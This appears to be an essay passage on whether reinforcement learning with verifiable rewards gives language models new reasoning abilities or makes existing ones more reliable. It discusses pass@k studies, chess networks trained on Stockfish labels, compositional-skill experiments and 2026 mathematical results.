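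Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the best move alone contains too little information, since it doesn't show whether the second-best move was almost as good or would have lost the queen. They suspect that predicting how strongly Stockfish preferred each move would largely close the gap. A network that predicts values also evaluates every legal move before it plays, while the copier runs only once, so some of the extra strength may come from the additional computation.

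The team's largest network, with 270 million weights, learned the values of moves and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The positions came from games between ordinary players, but Stockfish labelled them, so the players' skill didn't limit the network's. Stockfish still played better than the network. In games against other programs, the version that labelled the positions was rated 2713, and the network was rated 2299.

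### Rewarding right answers

A grader doesn't need to play better than the model it trains. If a question has a checkable answer, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one, or run the model's code to see if it passes a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with such rewards maximises

expected reward = Σ P(solution | question) × r(solution)

where r is 1 if the solution passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. In practice the model writes several solutions to each question, and training makes the tokens in the successful ones more likely and those in the failures less likely.

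The reward in this formula depends only on the final answer, not on whether a person would have written the solution. A solution that no person would have thought of gets the same reward as one from a textbook, and a perfect imitation of a student's wrong answer gets none. So this objective isn't subject to the argument that a model has no reason to learn what the writers of its training text didn't know. The formula also doesn't reward good reasoning, because a wrong argument that ends in the right number gets full credit.

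Human writing still matters in another way, because the model starts with the probabilities it learned in pretraining. It can learn from success only on questions that it sometimes gets right. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, it will almost certainly earn no reward in eight attempts. Some developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps an indirect link to what people write.

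### New abilities or old ones?

Does reinforcement learning add abilities, or does it make existing ones more reliable? Researchers usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem at each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Comparing pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) before and after reinforcement learning shows whether the original model could already find the solutions occasionally.

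*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

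This can happen if training makes a model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it always solves the first and never the second. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but its pass@50 falls from over 99% to 50%. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that current methods of reinforcement learning make a model more efficient without giving it new ways to reason. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

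A base model might reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked its reasoning by hand. Of the 25 hardest school problems that the model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Luck is also unlikely in programming, where the code has to pass every test. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reported a different result for AIME, a harder competition. When only solutions whose reasoning another language model judged sound were counted, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with 1,024 attempts.

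That reply now looks weaker. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the judging method by inserting errors into solutions. The judges accepted the corrupted reasoning almost as often as the original, and seemed mainly to check that it agreed with the final answer.

*Steepest Paths First* (November 2026) found less of a reversal than Yue's team had. On harder mathematics problems, training raised pass@1 from 54% to 65% but left pass@256 at about 90%. On the 50 hardest problems, the share with at least one sound solution rose from 46% to 56%, though the margin of error for the gain ranged from zero to 20 points. A second judge also found a ten-point gain. Training clearly made the model more reliable and may have enabled it to solve a few more problems.

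The best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what a model has practised. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions such as f and g but never the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them, and the skill transferred to new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found the same when a model had first learned the separate skills well. When earlier training had already taught the combined task, the model from before reinforcement learning matched the later model if allowed up to 32 attempts.

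*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition. Its problems chained several calculations, each using the result of the one before. After a model had seen examples with two calculations, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five. Without such examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan's result.

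The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), it helped most when pretraining had included a few fairly difficult problems, raising pass@128 on much longer problems by more than 22 points. When pretraining had covered the difficult problems thoroughly, there was little left to gain. The order of training problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence can take a model beyond what its base version can do.

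The dispute in late 2026 is mostly about how often reinforcement learning creates new combinations, and how much it depends on earlier training to do so. The distinction between adding an ability and uncovering one is also less sharp than it sounds. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but only the trained model solves the whole problem often enough to be useful. I think this explains much of the disagreement, because comparisons at 128 or 1,024 attempts mostly involve problems that the base model already solves sometimes.

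### Practice and generalisation

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning requires developers to decide what a model should practise. Sutskever discussed this in his November 2025 interview with Patel, where he also criticised models for generalising badly compared with people. He said that companies have teams producing new tasks for reinforcement learning, and suspected that they take inspiration from the tests they want their models to do well on. This could produce models that get excellent test scores but still make basic mistakes in ordinary work.

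He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. In his view, the second is likely to have the better career, and models resemble the first. He added that people are reliable at mathematics and programming, even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically, and he took this as a sign that people simply have a better way of learning. These comparisons are informal, and he offered no experiment that separates the effect of the objective from that of the network or the data.

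Sutskever also said that the usual form of reinforcement learning is inefficient, because a model may take thousands of steps before a grader scores the result, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. He expected developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through how well an attempt is going. The networks in Ruoss's study that predicted the chance of winning are an example.

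Mathematical results from 2026 show what prediction combined with further training can achieve. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder. On 2 December, Anthropic posted an internal Claude model's proof settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the model built a counterexample, and a formal version of the proof passed computer checks.

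No person had solved either problem, so a system that begins by predicting human text can go beyond what people have written, and the strict human ceiling is false for such systems. These results don't contradict Silver and Sutton's more careful claim, which was about imitation alone, because both models had further training. They also don't refute Sutskever, who complained about how much practice models need and how well it transfers, not about the hardest problem they can solve.

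To find out what prediction alone contributed, the companies could give the base version of each model many attempts at the same problem and run the results through a proof checker. A checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so lucky guesses would not count. If the base version succeeded after enough attempts, pretraining had already made it capable of finding the proof. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model that usually gets each step right can still be very unlikely to complete a proof with hundreds of steps.
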